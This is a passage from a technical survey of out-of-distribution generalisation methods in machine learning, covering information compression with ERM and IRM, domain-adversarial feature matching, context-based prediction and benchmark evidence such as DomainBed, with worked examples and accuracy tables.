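| Six environments, features mixed together | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.02 | 0.45 |

Adding compression to ERM works very well here. Adding it to IRM also works with three environments, but with six it is barely better than IRM alone. More environments should not make the problem harder in theory, so this is probably a failure of optimisation or tuning. Tuning required balancing two penalties, and the search tried 20 random settings. Compression with IRM also fell behind on photographs with coloured backgrounds, and Ahuja and colleagues suggested that better tuning could give compression more weight.

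In a classification test with partly informative stable features and six environments, compression reduced ERM's error from 0.33 to 0.26 but raised IRM's from 0.14 to 0.19. With only three environments, all four methods performed about as well as guessing.

The coloured digits show the same division. The covariate-shift version here has ten classes, and its test colours are random.

| Accuracy in the test environment | ERM | IRM | ERM with compression | IRM with compression |
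|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate-shift Colored MNIST | 60.3% | 61.5% | 71.8% | 71.8% |
| Original Colored MNIST | 16.8% | 67.0% | 50.2% | 67.7% |

Compression raised accuracy by over ten points on the covariate-shift version, but a network trained on randomly coloured digits reached 99%, so most of the gap remained. On the original version, ERM with compression did no better than guessing. These results again depend on using test images to choose settings. When settings were chosen using the training environments, every method scored below 20% on the original version.

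Li and colleagues combine the same two ideas in a different objective, which they maximise over phi:

I(phi(X); Y) − λ I(Y; E | phi(X)) − β I(X; phi(X)).

The λ term penalises any information the environment adds about the label once the features are known, and the β term encourages compression. On the covariate-shift digits, their method scored 66.9% without compression, 69.5% without the invariance term and 74.2% with both. The last figure varied by almost five points between runs, so the benefit of combining the terms is uncertain. They report 11.2% for ERM, whereas Ahuja and colleagues found 60.3%, so the size of the improvement over ERM depends heavily on the set-up.

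There is some evidence that compression makes predictors more invariant as well as more accurate. In *Towards Understanding Variants of Invariant Risk Minimization through the Lens of Calibration*, Yoshida and Naganuma (2024) compared several practical forms of IRM by how much their calibration error varied between environments, and found that it varied least for IRM with compression. This measure is imperfect because a predictor can score well on it by being equally overconfident in every environment, but they found that this was rare in practice.

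### When the unstable feature is simpler

Compression favours the feature with less entropy, which may not be the stable one. Deng and Jia give two examples in which compression favours the unstable feature. Both have one stable feature z, whose sign gives the label (ignoring label noise for simplicity), and one unstable feature u.

In one example, z equals u plus noise:

| Environment | u | Noise | z | Labels |
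|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training 1 | −2 | −1 or 1 | −3 or −1 | All negative |
| Training 2 | 2 | −1 or 1 | 1 or 3 | All positive |
| New | 1 | −2 or 2 | −1 or 3 | Half positive |

The sign of u gives the correct label throughout training. Within each training environment u is constant, so it does little more than identify the environment and has zero entropy, while z has one bit. Both ERM and IRM with compression therefore select u and get half of the new examples wrong. Both values of z in the new examples occurred in training, so a rule based on z would have made no errors.

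In the other example, the stable feature z is equally likely to be −4, −3, −2, 2, 3 or 4. The unstable feature u is 1 for positive labels and −1 for negative ones in one training environment, and 0.5 and −0.5 in the other. In each environment, u has one bit of entropy and z has 2.58, so compression selects u again. If a new environment reverses the signs of u, the resulting rule is always wrong. A nonlinear phi could reduce z to its sign, which also has one bit of entropy, but compression would then favour neither feature.

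Deng and Jia prove more generally that ERM and IRM both fail, with or without compression, if a linear rule on the unstable features can separate the classes perfectly across all the training environments and those features have less entropy than the stable ones in each environment. Perfect separation becomes easier as the number of unstable features grows. If each environment contributes one point per class and there are fewer than half as many environments as unstable features, some linear rule will probably separate the points. With 200 unstable features, this could happen with up to 99 environments. Aubin and colleagues had similarly warned that, with enough features, IRM may accept a background rule because the rule has no training error.

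The repair that Deng and Jia propose asks a person whether the selected features matter:

1. Train a linear representation using ERM with compression.
2. Split the input into the directions that phi uses and those it ignores.
3. Take one training example and make two copies. Set the used directions to large negative values in one copy and large positive values in the other, leaving the ignored directions unchanged.
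4. Ask someone to label both copies. If the labels are the same, the used directions don't affect the label, so remove them from the input and start again. If the labels differ, keep the representation.

For a cow photograph, this could mean changing the background from sand to grass and checking that the animal is still a cow. Under the linear model and the weaker overlap condition, the method provably finds the stable features, even with one training environment. Like the image pairs Bai and colleagues used, the new labels supply information that the training data lack. However, the altered inputs must make sense to the person labelling them, which would be difficult for molecules or features that mix many pixels.

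Deng and Jia tested the method on synthetic data with three training environments. In their cow test, animal and background match 100% of the time, and in the other two tests the unstable features have less entropy than the stable ones. The table gives error rates.

| Test | ERM | IRM | ERM with compression | IRM with compression | With labelled copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cows and camels, 100% match | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.22 |
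| Stable feature equals unstable feature plus noise | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.00 |
| Unstable feature depends on the label | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.11 |

In the last test, the stable features separate the classes by a much wider gap than the unstable ones, so ordinary ERM mostly uses the stable ones. Adding compression raised its error from 0.18 to 0.50, which is strong evidence that compression can make a good predictor useless. The labelled copies prevented this in most runs, and Deng and Jia attribute the remaining errors to using variance in place of entropy. On their version of the original Colored MNIST, the method reached 60.0% accuracy, compared with 43.8% for IRM with compression and 9.9% for ERM with or without compression.

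## Whether a representation should carry information about its environment

Compression removes whatever information prediction doesn't need. A more targeted approach removes information about the environment, so that the predictor can't treat inputs differently based on which hospital or camera they came from. The opposite approach gives the predictor extra information about the environment, because the correct prediction for the same input can differ between environments. The better choice depends on how the new environment relates to the known ones and whether unlabelled data is available there.

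### Making environments indistinguishable

Domain-adversarial training tries to give phi(X) the same distribution in every environment. Ganin and colleagues introduced it for problems with a labelled source environment and a target environment that supplies only unlabelled inputs. Tachet des Combes, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift*, describe its three networks:

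- phi, which turns an input into features
- the head, which predicts the label from the features
- a discriminator, which guesses from the features whether the input came from the source or the target

The head learns from the source labels, and the discriminator learns to identify the environment. Phi learns to lower the head's loss and raise the discriminator's. If a good discriminator does no better than chance, the features have about the same distribution in both environments. Researchers also use the method across several training environments when they have no data from the new one. The constraint on the feature distributions does not use the labels, unlike IRM's constraint, which compares the best predictions given the features.

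The usual justification is a bound from domain adaptation theory:

target risk ≤ source risk + D + λ.

D measures how far apart the two feature distributions are, counting only differences that the available heads can detect. λ is the lowest sum of source and target risk that a single head can achieve on those features. Training lowers the source risk and D, but measuring λ requires target labels, so phi can raise λ undetected.

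*On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives an example where removing information about the environment prevents generalisation to the target. Source inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0, with label 1 above −0.5. Target inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2, with label 1 below 1.5. The rule "1 if x is between −0.5 and 1.5" makes no errors in either environment. Suppose phi adds 1 to source inputs and subtracts 1 from target inputs. The features in each environment are then spread evenly between 0 and 1, so no discriminator can separate the environments. But a feature of 0.8 has label 1 in the source and label 0 in the target. Every head is wrong about each feature value in exactly one environment, so a head that is perfect on the source is wrong on every target input.

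Phi can also pass the discriminator's test while using information about the environment internally. In the scanner-stamp example, phi could read the stamp, apply that scanner's rule and output only the label. The output would be 0 or 1 equally often in both training environments, so it would reveal nothing about the scanner. But it would be wrong when the rule changed.

### The cost of unequal label frequencies

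Matching also forces errors when the label is more common in one environment than in the other. Zhao and colleagues prove that

source error + target error ≥ ½ (d_Y − d_phi)²

whenever d_Y is at least d_phi. Here d_Y is the Jensen–Shannon distance between the two label distributions, and d_phi is the same distance between the two feature distributions. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap.

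In the chest X-rays that Zech and colleagues studied, the two hospitals' pneumonia rates were 34.2% and 1.2%, which gives d_Y² = 0.163. If the features matched perfectly across the hospitals, the two error rates would add up to at least 8.2 percentage points.

Zhao and colleagues note that their bound isn't always the tightest possible, and a simpler argument gives a much higher one here. If the feature distributions are identical, the head must predict pneumonia equally often at both hospitals. Its error rate at each hospital is at least the gap between how often it predicts pneumonia and how often pneumonia occurs there, so the two error rates add up to at least 34.2 − 1.2 = 33 points. A head that always predicts "no pneumonia" has a total of 35.4 points, so a head using perfectly matched features can improve on it by at most 2.4 points.

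In another experiment, domain-adversarial networks were trained on pairs of digit datasets with different label frequencies. Target accuracy rose within ten iterations, then slowly fell while accuracy on the source training data kept rising.

### Matching within each label

A natural fix is to match the features separately for each label, so that p(phi(x) | y) is the same in both environments. Unlike full matching, this allows a perfect predictor when label frequencies differ between environments. Tachet des Combes and colleagues prove that, under this condition, the sum of any head's source and target error rates is at most twice its error rate on its worst source class.

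Since the target has no labels, the method estimates its label frequencies from the head's predictions. Suppose half the source animals are cows, and the head labels 90% of cows and 20% of camels as cows. If it labels 34% of the target animals as cows, then 20% of them really are cows, because 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.34. The method then counts each source cow 0.4 times and each source camel 1.6 times before matching the features. The estimate is reliable only if label-conditional matching already holds, so training alternates between estimating the weights and improving the features.

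In some of their tests, they kept only 30% of the source examples from half of the classes. The table gives the best target accuracy reached during training, so it does not show any later decline.

| Task | No matching | Domain-adversarial | With class weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 77.2% | 93.2% | 94.9% |
| Synthetic to real images | 48.4% | 61.9% | 63.5% |
| Synthetic to real, unbalanced source | 49.0% | 52.9% | 60.2% |
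| Office-Home, unbalanced source | 51.3% | 51.8% | 57.6% |

Ordinary matching helped a lot when the classes were fairly balanced and much less when they weren't, as the theory predicts. On unbalanced digits, using the true class weights only in the matching step raised accuracy from 83.2% to 94.4%, while using them only in the head's loss raised it to 84.5%. Most of the lost accuracy therefore came from matching the wrong distributions.

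Matching averages may be enough. Huh and Baidya (2022), in *The Missing Invariance Principle Found*, require the average output for each label to be the same in every environment, and their practical penalty compares the average of f(X) × Y. If the digit, colour and label in the original Colored MNIST are coded as −1 or 1, the rule f = a × digit + b × colour gives an average of 0.5a + 0.6b in one training environment and 0.5a + 0.8b in the other. These are equal only if b = 0. In a similar regression problem with two features, two wrong rules also satisfy IRMv1's constraint, and one of them has a lower training loss than the right rule. However, Huh and Baidya assume that labels are equally common in every environment. If they aren't, the penalty can rule out stable features too.

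### Matching values instead of frequencies

Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath (2019) object in *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* that matching does not account for the information phi discards. In their example, the label is positive when x2 is above zero. The coordinates x1 and x2 always have opposite signs in the source and the same sign in the target, but each coordinate has the same distribution in both. If phi keeps only x2, the head can be right in both environments. If phi keeps only x1, the rule "positive if x1 is below zero" makes no errors in the source and is always wrong in the target. Domain-adversarial training scores the two representations equally, because both have zero source error and perfectly matched features.

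When phi merges inputs, p(y | phi(x)) can differ between environments even if p(y | x) is the same everywhere. This is because p(y | phi(x)) averages p(y | x) over all the inputs with the same features, and the weights in that average can differ between environments. An invertible phi avoids this problem, and so does one that merges only inputs with the same label probabilities. But an invertible phi can't create overlap between environments that share no inputs.

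Johansson and colleagues therefore bound the target risk by three terms. The first is the source loss, reweighted towards feature values that are common in the target. The second penalises target feature values that are rare in the source, but differences in frequency alone don't add to it if the source covers the target well enough. The third measures how much more phi's loss of information raises the error in the target than in the source, which nobody can compute without target labels.

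They tested this by removing digit classes from the target one at a time while leaving the source unchanged. The source still covered every remaining digit, so ordinary training should have worked well, but domain-adversarial networks got steadily worse as more classes were removed. A new head fitted to target labels on the same features did almost as well as a network trained entirely on the target. The features had therefore kept most of the label information, but the source-trained head often mapped them to the wrong labels.

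The result by Ruan and colleagues described earlier defines overlap exactly. An optimal representation keeps the label information and has the same support in every environment. A feature that gave a perfect diagnosis would take the values "yes" and "no" at both hospitals, so it would meet this condition however much the disease rates differed, while full distribution matching would rule it out if they differed at all. The result relies on two assumptions. The first, for zero-one loss, is that each label is the best prediction for some input in every environment. The second is that the best prediction for an input is the same wherever that input occurs, which fails if the hospitals label the same image differently, as the two in the pneumonia study could have done.

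Matching supports depends heavily on knowing the target, as an experiment by Ruan and colleagues shows. They trained representations on PACS, a dataset of images in four styles, then deliberately chose heads that fitted the source but did badly on the target. The average log-likelihood on the target, where 0 is perfect, was −0.8 when the representation had been trained on all four styles and −4.2 when it had not been trained on the target style.

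In practice, they penalise the information that the features carry about the environment, which is stricter than matching supports. When labels are available, they apply the penalty within each label, which avoids the problems caused by label frequencies that differ between environments.

### Choosing the invariance from the causal structure

Wang and Veitch (2022), in *The Causal Structure of Domain Invariant Supervised Representation Learning*, argue that these conditions suit different problems. They start from unwanted factors, such as the lighting in a clinic, that affect the input but don't cause the label. An ideal phi doesn't change when such a factor changes. What stays the same across environments for this phi depends on how the data arise:

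| Causal structure | Example | Same in every environment |
|---|---|---|
| The label affects the input | Eye disease changes a photograph of the retina | phi(X) given Y |
| A hidden factor affects both the label and an unwanted factor, and the relevant input precedes the label | A reviewer's mood is linked to whether readers call the review helpful | phi(X) |
| The input includes causes of the label, and perhaps effects | Medical tests used to predict a disease | Y given phi(X) |

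They warn that enforcing the wrong condition can make a predictor rely more on unwanted factors. Suppose visible damage to the retina fully determines the diagnosis, and 20% of patients have it at clinic A and 60% at clinic B. Half of the healthy patients' photographs at clinic A are overexposed, and none are at clinic B. The feature "damaged or overexposed" is then present in 60% of photographs at both clinics, so it satisfies full distribution matching. Using it as the diagnosis gives error rates of 40% at clinic A and 0% at clinic B. No predictor with matched features can have a lower sum of the two error rates, so training can favour a predictor that uses exposure. Matching distributions within each label would rule out this feature but allow the damage itself.

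Finding the right invariance guarantees robust prediction only for some causal structures. If the input includes causes of the label, as in the medical-test example, the best head on the ideal features works in every environment. If the label affects the input, the risk changes between environments only when the label frequencies change. In the review example, there may be no fixed predictor that works in every environment.

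Changing the unwanted factor directly, such as by adjusting the brightness of each photograph, is valid under all three structures. But it is a complete solution only if the changes cover all the effects the factor can have and leave the relevant parts of the image unchanged.

### Using the environment as context

Hiding the environment is most costly when the correct prediction depends on it. Suppose healthy tissue gives a reading of −1 and diseased tissue a reading of 1, and both are equally common, but each scanner adds its own constant:

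| Scanner | Healthy | Diseased | Average reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (adds 0) | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| B (adds 2) | 1 | 3 | 2 |

A reading of 1 means disease on scanner A and health on scanner B. A predictor that sees only the reading is therefore wrong at least 25% of the time. IRM's exact constraint allows only a constant representation phi, and a predictor that uses it is wrong half the time. Comparing each reading with the scanner's average gives no errors, and computing the average doesn't require labels.

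Marginal transfer learning uses this kind of information. Its predictor f(P, x) receives an input x and a sample P of unlabelled inputs from the same environment. The underlying hypothesis, as *Domain Generalization by Marginal Transfer Learning* (2017) puts it, is that the distribution of inputs carries information about the prediction task. Blanchard and colleagues first built this into a support vector machine in 2011, according to *Domain Generalization via Invariant Feature Representation* (2013). *Domain Generalization by Functional Regression* (2023) gives the similarity measure in a later version:

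k((P1, x1), (P2, x2)) = k_env(P1, P2) × k_input(x1, x2).

A training example therefore has a strong influence on a prediction only if its input and its environment both resemble the new ones.

Müller, Kühmichel and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Context-Aware Domain Generalization*, work out when this can help. Let S be the unlabelled sample. S can improve on the best predictor that uses x alone only if

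I(E; S | X) > 0 and I(Y; E | X) > 0.

A sample S from the environment can improve prediction only if it provides information about the environment that x doesn't, and the environment provides information about the label that x doesn't. It therefore can't help under covariate shift or when x already identifies the environment. If S identifies the environment exactly, the second condition is sufficient.

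I(Y; E | X) is zero exactly when a label-preserving representation exists, so context can help only when there is none. In the scanner example it is 0.5 bits, because half of the readings are 1 and the scanner determines the label for those. In Colored MNIST it is about 0.012 bits, so context could barely lower the training loss.

Müller and colleagues check the conditions by comparing models trained with and without context or environment labels. The comparison can be misleading if the models are too simple. For example, a linear model might benefit from context only because it can't represent a nonlinear p(y | x).

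Gupta, Jegelka and colleagues (2023), in *Context is Environment*, argue that compressing the sample into one summary loses details of individual examples. They borrow in-context learning from language models, which adapt to the text that precedes a question. During training, the network receives a sequence of inputs from one environment and predicts each label from the current input and the earlier inputs, without their labels. The ideal version of this method is the same as ERM when there are no earlier inputs. As the sequence grows, the ideal version's log loss approaches H(Y | X, E), the loss of an ideal predictor that is also given the environment, if the sequence reveals the environment's relevant features.

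### Hidden causes of the label

*When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) argues that real problems often need environment-specific rules because some causes go unrecorded. For example, each state's economic policies may affect both household income and who receives food stamps. If an unrecorded cause U affects both X and Y, and its distribution changes between environments, then p(x), p(y), p(x | y) and p(y | x) can all change at once, even though the distribution of X and Y given U stays the same.

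Suppose U is 0 in one environment and 4 in another, X is U plus a little noise, and Y = X − 3U. Within each environment, Y rises by 1 for each unit of X. But the average of (X, Y) is (0, 0) in the first environment and (4, −8) in the second, so a line fitted to the pooled data has a slope of about −2. Adding the environment's average X as a second input recovers the right rule, Y = X − 3 × average.

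Reddy and colleagues found the same pattern in simulated data. Ordinary regression learned the wrong slope, and IRM behaved similarly. Adding summary statistics of each environment recovered the right slope, and adding an observed proxy for U reduced the error further.

Their general theorem is less convincing. It equates the information that predictions give about the label with I(phi(X); Y | E), minus any information the head fails to use. This can't hold in general. In the earlier example, the label equals u in one environment and 1 − u in the other, so u carries no information about the label by itself but a full bit once the environment is known. The equation still fails if the environment also makes u slightly more or less common, as the theorem's assumptions require. I(phi(X); Y | E) describes what a predictor could achieve if it also knew the environment. This is a reason to provide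 context, but it doesn't explain why a predictor without context would do well.

Reddy and colleagues also measured shifts in eight tabular datasets, including food stamps and hospital readmission. Their estimates of I(Y; E | X) range from 0.37 to 2.13, but the chain rule and their other estimates imply values between 0.02 and 0.42. The relation between X and Y may therefore vary much less between environments than they report. Finding several kinds of shift together is only indirect evidence of a hidden cause.

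Their models were more accurate in new environments when they used more inputs than just the clearest causes of the label. For boosted decision trees, average accuracy was 69.9% with only the clearest causes, 76.7% with a wider set of likely causes and 77.0% with all inputs. For a neural network, the figures were 69.7%, 73.8% and 73.3%. Most of the gain came from adding likely causes. These are averages over random, untuned settings, and the comparison varied the inputs rather than the context, so it is weak evidence for environment-specific rules. The earlier comparison in *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* is more direct evidence, although the benefit of environment information in that comparison depended heavily on the features.

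### A new environment with a new rule

We can compare the two approaches by adding a stable feature to the scanner example. This feature matches the label 75% of the time on every scanner, and its errors are unrelated to the reading. A method that hides the environment can use only this feature. A context method compares each reading with the scanner's average. Without an unlabelled sample from the scanner, it uses the best pooled rule, which relies on the stable feature only when the reading is 1.

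| New environment | Stable feature alone | Context method |
|---|---|---|
| Like scanner A or B, with unlabelled readings | 75% | 100% |
| Like scanner A or B, without them | 75% | 87.5% on average |
| Adds 7, with unlabelled readings | 75% | 100% if the method learned to compare readings with the average |
| Like scanner A, but disease lowers the reading | 75% | 0% |

Context is better when new environments follow the known rules, or vary in a way that can be detected from the unlabelled data. If every new scanner resembles A or B but some reverse the rule, context has the higher average accuracy as long as fewer than a quarter of them reverse it. Under the worst-case criterion, the stable feature is better if even one new scanner might reverse the rule.

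Gupta and colleagues prove a guarantee for new environments that reflects this limit. They assume that the data for each label follow a Gaussian distribution, and they describe an environment by each label's frequency and the mean and spread of its data. Under these assumptions, some in-context method predicts optimally in any new environment whose description is closer to that of a training environment than to that of any training environment with its labels swapped. If scanners differ only in their average readings for healthy and diseased tissue, the guarantee covers every scanner on which disease raises the reading, but none on which disease lowers it. Unlabelled readings can reveal two groups of patients, but not which group is ill.

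Müller and colleagues propose using context only in familiar environments. They measure how far the summary of a new sample is from its nearest neighbours among the training samples, and switch to a more robust model if the distance is too large. If the summary is the average reading, this test would flag the scanner that adds 7, even though context may work perfectly there, and miss the scanner that reverses the rule.

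Including the stable feature in the sample would make the reversal detectable without labels, because the feature agrees with a high reading 75% of the time on the known scanners but only 25% of the time on the reversed one. A method could use the stable feature's predictions as rough labels, learn from them that low readings now indicate disease, and reach 100% accuracy. Eastwood and colleagues developed such a method, which assumes that the stable and unstable features are independent given the label. But Reddy and colleagues note that ERM remained competitive with it on a medical dataset not built for the method.

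## Which methods do better on real data

Discarding an unstable feature helps only if the feature misleads often enough, or badly enough, to outweigh the accuracy it adds the rest of the time. On most public benchmarks, empirical risk minimisation (ERM) with all the available features does about as well as any specialised method. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) does far better than ERM when researchers deliberately reverse a correlation. Researchers disagree about which of these situations real new environments resemble.

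### DomainBed and the role of tuning

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) built the DomainBed suite to compare methods under the same conditions. It contains seven published datasets, each divided into several environments. They trained on all but one environment, measured accuracy on the one left out, and repeated this for each environment.

Every method has settings to choose, such as the weight of IRM's penalty, and Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared three ways of choosing them:

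- accuracy on unused images from the training environments
- accuracy on a training environment left out for this purpose
- accuracy on images from the test environment, which a real user would not have

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020) argues that a method is incomplete unless it specifies how to choose its settings. It found that when every method was tuned with the same care, no specialised method beat ERM by more than about one percentage point on average. *Spawrious* (2023) describes this result as showing that all the methods perform about the same.

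Relying on an unstable feature usually raises accuracy on held-out images from the training environments, so choosing hyperparameters by that accuracy favours models that rely on the feature. This happened when Kamath and colleagues tuned IRM on Colored MNIST. Leaving out one training environment and choosing hyperparameters by accuracy on it helps only if the feature is less reliable there.

*An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) found that specialised methods gave significant gains over ERM on medical data with artificial shortcuts only when the shortcut was extremely strong. In those cases ERM relied completely on the shortcut and did worse than chance once the shortcut reversed. The specialised methods still did much worse than a model trained on data without the shortcut.

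### All features against causal features

The argument for IRM is partly causal, since a label's relation to its direct causes should survive changes elsewhere. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, tested this idea on 16 classification tasks with tabular data on health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. They used published research and expert advice to sort the features of each task into overlapping groups:

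- causal features almost certainly influence the label, and the label is unlikely to influence them
- arguably causal features include the causal ones, plus those that plausibly influence the label even if the label may also influence them
- anti-causal features are almost certainly effects of the label

In the diabetes task, the environments are racial groups. The task has 25 features, of which 4 count as causal and 17 as arguably causal. Education and former smoking count as causal, obesity as arguably causal, and high blood pressure as anti-causal. The task of predicting deaths in hospital has 7,491 features, of which 5 count as causal and 1,445 as arguably causal.

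Nastl and Hardt trained about 42,000 models, including boosted trees and neural networks, and chose settings using data from the training environments.

| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| Which features gave the best accuracy in new environments? | All features, in 16 of 16 tasks (within the margin of error) |
| Did accuracy fall less with all features than with causal ones? | Significantly less in 7 of 16 tasks |
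| Did adding anti-causal features to the causal ones help in new environments? | Yes, in 5 of 5 tasks |
| Did IRM or four related methods beat standard models that used arguably causal features? | No, in any of 8 tasks |

The causal features often contained too little information. In seven tasks, models that used only causal features mostly predicted the more common label. The comparison therefore measures both how much performance is lost by discarding information and how stable the remaining features are. Models with only anti-causal features did extremely badly in new environments in two of the five tasks. Adding those features to the causal ones still helped, so an unstable feature can evidently be useful alongside others.

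Nastl and Hardt checked whether misclassified features could explain the results by removing causal features one at a time and by testing 500 random subsets of features for each task. Removing a causal feature improved accuracy in new environments on only one task, which was predicting whether students answer questions correctly. The removed feature was the skill being tested, which is clearly a cause of the label, so this result doesn't favour causal predictors either.

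They suggest a simple explanation for why using everything works. If environments differ only in how common each example is, the best predictor in one is also best in the others. This is correct if the change in frequency depends only on the input, which is covariate shift with support overlap. If it also depends on the label, the best prediction for an input can change.

Causal relations can also vary between places. In Nastl and Hardt's example, smaller classes seem to have improved teaching outcomes much more in Tennessee than in California. A predictor based on class size would then transfer badly even though it uses a real cause.

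In *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) replied that the supposedly causal features were often the least stable. They looked at the three tasks where using all features helped most. Place of birth and race count as causal features for predicting income, but their relation to the label changed a lot between environments. Many features outside the causal groups barely changed, so a model with all the features could use stable information that the causal model lacked.

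This weakens the study as a test of causal theory, though not as practical advice to use all the features. It doesn't prove that Nastl and Hardt misclassified anything. The theory predicts a stable relation between the label and all its direct causes together, so a single cause's relation to the label can still change when another cause becomes more common. Unrecorded causes could have the same effect, as Machlanski and colleagues note.

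Machlanski and colleagues also simulated data from the equation

y = a x + s (b · r) + noise,

where x is the causal feature, r is a list of other features, and s is 1 in training. Linear regression on everything did better when s stayed at 1, and regression on x alone did better when s became −1. If the features are independent, the rule trained on everything has an extra squared error proportional to (1 − s)², while the error from ignoring r is proportional to s². Ignoring r is therefore better only if s falls below one half. (Because r appears in the equation that produces y, this is an example of an unstable relation rather than a clearly non-causal one.)

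### Benchmarks that do not penalise unstable features

On many benchmarks, models that are more accurate in the training environments are also more accurate in the new one, a pattern called accuracy on the line. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that such benchmarks cannot test whether a method avoids harmful unstable features, an objection that also applies to DomainBed. A method gains nothing by discarding correlations that also help in the new environment.

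They derive conditions under which a shift reveals a model's reliance on unstable features, and show that accuracy on the line disappears when those conditions hold. An earlier workshop paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, describes such a condition in words: the unstable feature's correlation with the label must reverse in the new environment, or the feature must become much noisier relative to the information it carries.

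As an example, let the label y be −1 or 1 with equal probability. A stable measurement has mean y and variance 1 in every environment. An unstable one has mean b × y and variance 1, where b is 1 in training. The two measurements have independent errors. Each model adds k times the unstable measurement to the stable one and predicts the sign of the sum. The table gives the accuracy of three such models.

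| Weight k | Training, b = 1 | New, b = 0.8 | New, b = 0 | New, b = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| 0.5 | 91.0% | 89.5% | 81.4% | 67.3% |
| 1 | 92.1% | 89.8% | 76.0% | 50.0% |

At b = 0.8, the models rank as they did in training, so the model that relies most on the unstable measurement would score best on a benchmark with this shift. At b = 0 or −1, the ranking reverses. A model that uses only the stable measurement does better than the model with k = 1 once b falls below 0.41. It also does better if b stays at 1 but the variance of the unstable measurement more than triples.

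Salaudeen and colleagues audited leading datasets and found that most still show accuracy on the line. According to Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), the audit covered image datasets from DomainBed and WILDS, and also found unstable correlations in CivilComments, a collection of online comments. Stanford HAI gives a medical example of what a benchmark should include. Many X-rays of collapsed lungs show a chest tube, which doctors insert after the diagnosis, so a model that relies on the tube will miss untreated patients.

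*Spawrious* describes a similar gap. A satellite-image dataset in WILDS tests models on images from later years but doesn't reverse the correlations seen in training. Waterbirds and CelebA contain misleading correlations but no new environments. Colored MNIST has both, but it is artificial.

On this argument, ERM's results on DomainBed are good evidence that it copes with the shifts in those datasets, but weak evidence about shifts that make a correlation harmful. However, the argument doesn't show that harmful shifts are common. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (2024) goes further and counts a spurious-correlation benchmark as valid only if ERM fails on it. That is reasonable for comparing remedies, but benchmarks chosen this way can't be used to estimate how often ERM fails in practice. Nastl and Hardt reasonably say that supporters of causal methods should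 provide real datasets where those methods succeed. They mention two promising candidates, predicting pneumonia deaths outside hospital and predicting hospital deaths after a change of record system.

Benchmarks that look harmless on average may hide some harmful shifts. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched standard test sets for groups of examples on which models with higher training-environment accuracy did worse. According to the abstract, these groups sometimes made up over half the test set. For instance, MIT EECS's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* reports that chest X-ray models with better overall accuracy did worse on patients with pleural conditions. Because the search looks for examples that break the usual pattern, the results don't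 show how often that pattern would fail at a whole new hospital.

*Accuracy on the wrong line* reports that label noise together with irrelevant features can also be enough to make accuracy in the training environments negatively correlated with accuracy in new ones.

### IRM variants on image datasets

Yoshida and Slavakis compare the methods on both kinds of shift. In the coloured digits and coloured clothing, a correlation between colour and label changes between environments. In the other two datasets, the environments differ in the kinds of image they contain. PACS has four styles of image, and VLCS has four collections of photographs. All the methods used the same medium-sized network, ResNet-18. Bayesian IRM averages over plausible heads to reduce overfitting, and BLOC-IRM uses a different approximation to IRM's constraint. The table gives accuracy in the test environments.

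| Dataset | ERM | IRMv1 | Bayesian IRM | BLOC-IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | 30.9% | 64.7% | 66.5% | 67.2% |
| Coloured clothing | 28.4% | 74.3% | 75.5% | 67.3% |
| PACS | 76.7% | 75.5% | 76.3% | 71.3% |
| VLCS | 57.7% | 58.4% | 56.7% | 51.2% |
| Average | 48.4% | 68.2% | 68.8% | 64.2% |

On average, IRMv1 beats ERM by about 20 points, but the whole advantage comes from the coloured datasets. On PACS and VLCS, ERM averages 67.2% and IRMv1 67.0%. Stanford HAI's article warns against averaging across datasets because it can hide important differences between them.

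Calibration follows the same pattern. Compared with ERM, IRMv1 reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 57.9 points to 10.4 on coloured digits, but increased it slightly on PACS and VLCS.

The extra penalties that Yoshida and Slavakis propose don't change this conclusion. The one that worked better on images helped on coloured digits, but it raised IRMv1's accuracy by at most half a point on the other three datasets. They also found that IRMv1's penalty on coloured digits approached zero late in training, while models with a higher penalty did better in the test environment, so a low training penalty is a poor guide for choosing a model.

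### Shortcuts in text

The strongest recent evidence for IRM comes from Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*. They trained classifiers to judge whether book reviews were helpful, sort news articles into four topics, and tell thrillers from romances by their plot descriptions. They used ERM and IRMv1 to train linear heads on the same frozen features from DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model, so differences in the results come from the training objective.

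They created shortcuts in three ways, each with two training environments and a test environment that reversed the shortcut:

- In the label-generated version, they flipped 20% of the labels, then inserted words associated with a class. The words matched the label 70% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other and never in the test environment.
- In the confounded version, a hidden variable influenced both the label and the inserted words. The words misrepresented this variable 1% of the time in one training environment, 10% in the other and always in the test environment.
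- In the selection version, they kept or dropped texts so that an existing feature agreed with the label in 70%, 90% and none of the examples.

The table gives accuracy in the test environment.

| Shortcut | Reviews: ERM | Reviews: IRM | News: ERM | News: IRM | Plots: ERM | Plots: IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label-generated | 11.7% | 67.2% | 41.7% | 79.8% | 14.7% | 72.8% |
| Confounded | 50.1% | 63.8% | 24.4% | 69.9% | 62.2% | 69.1% |
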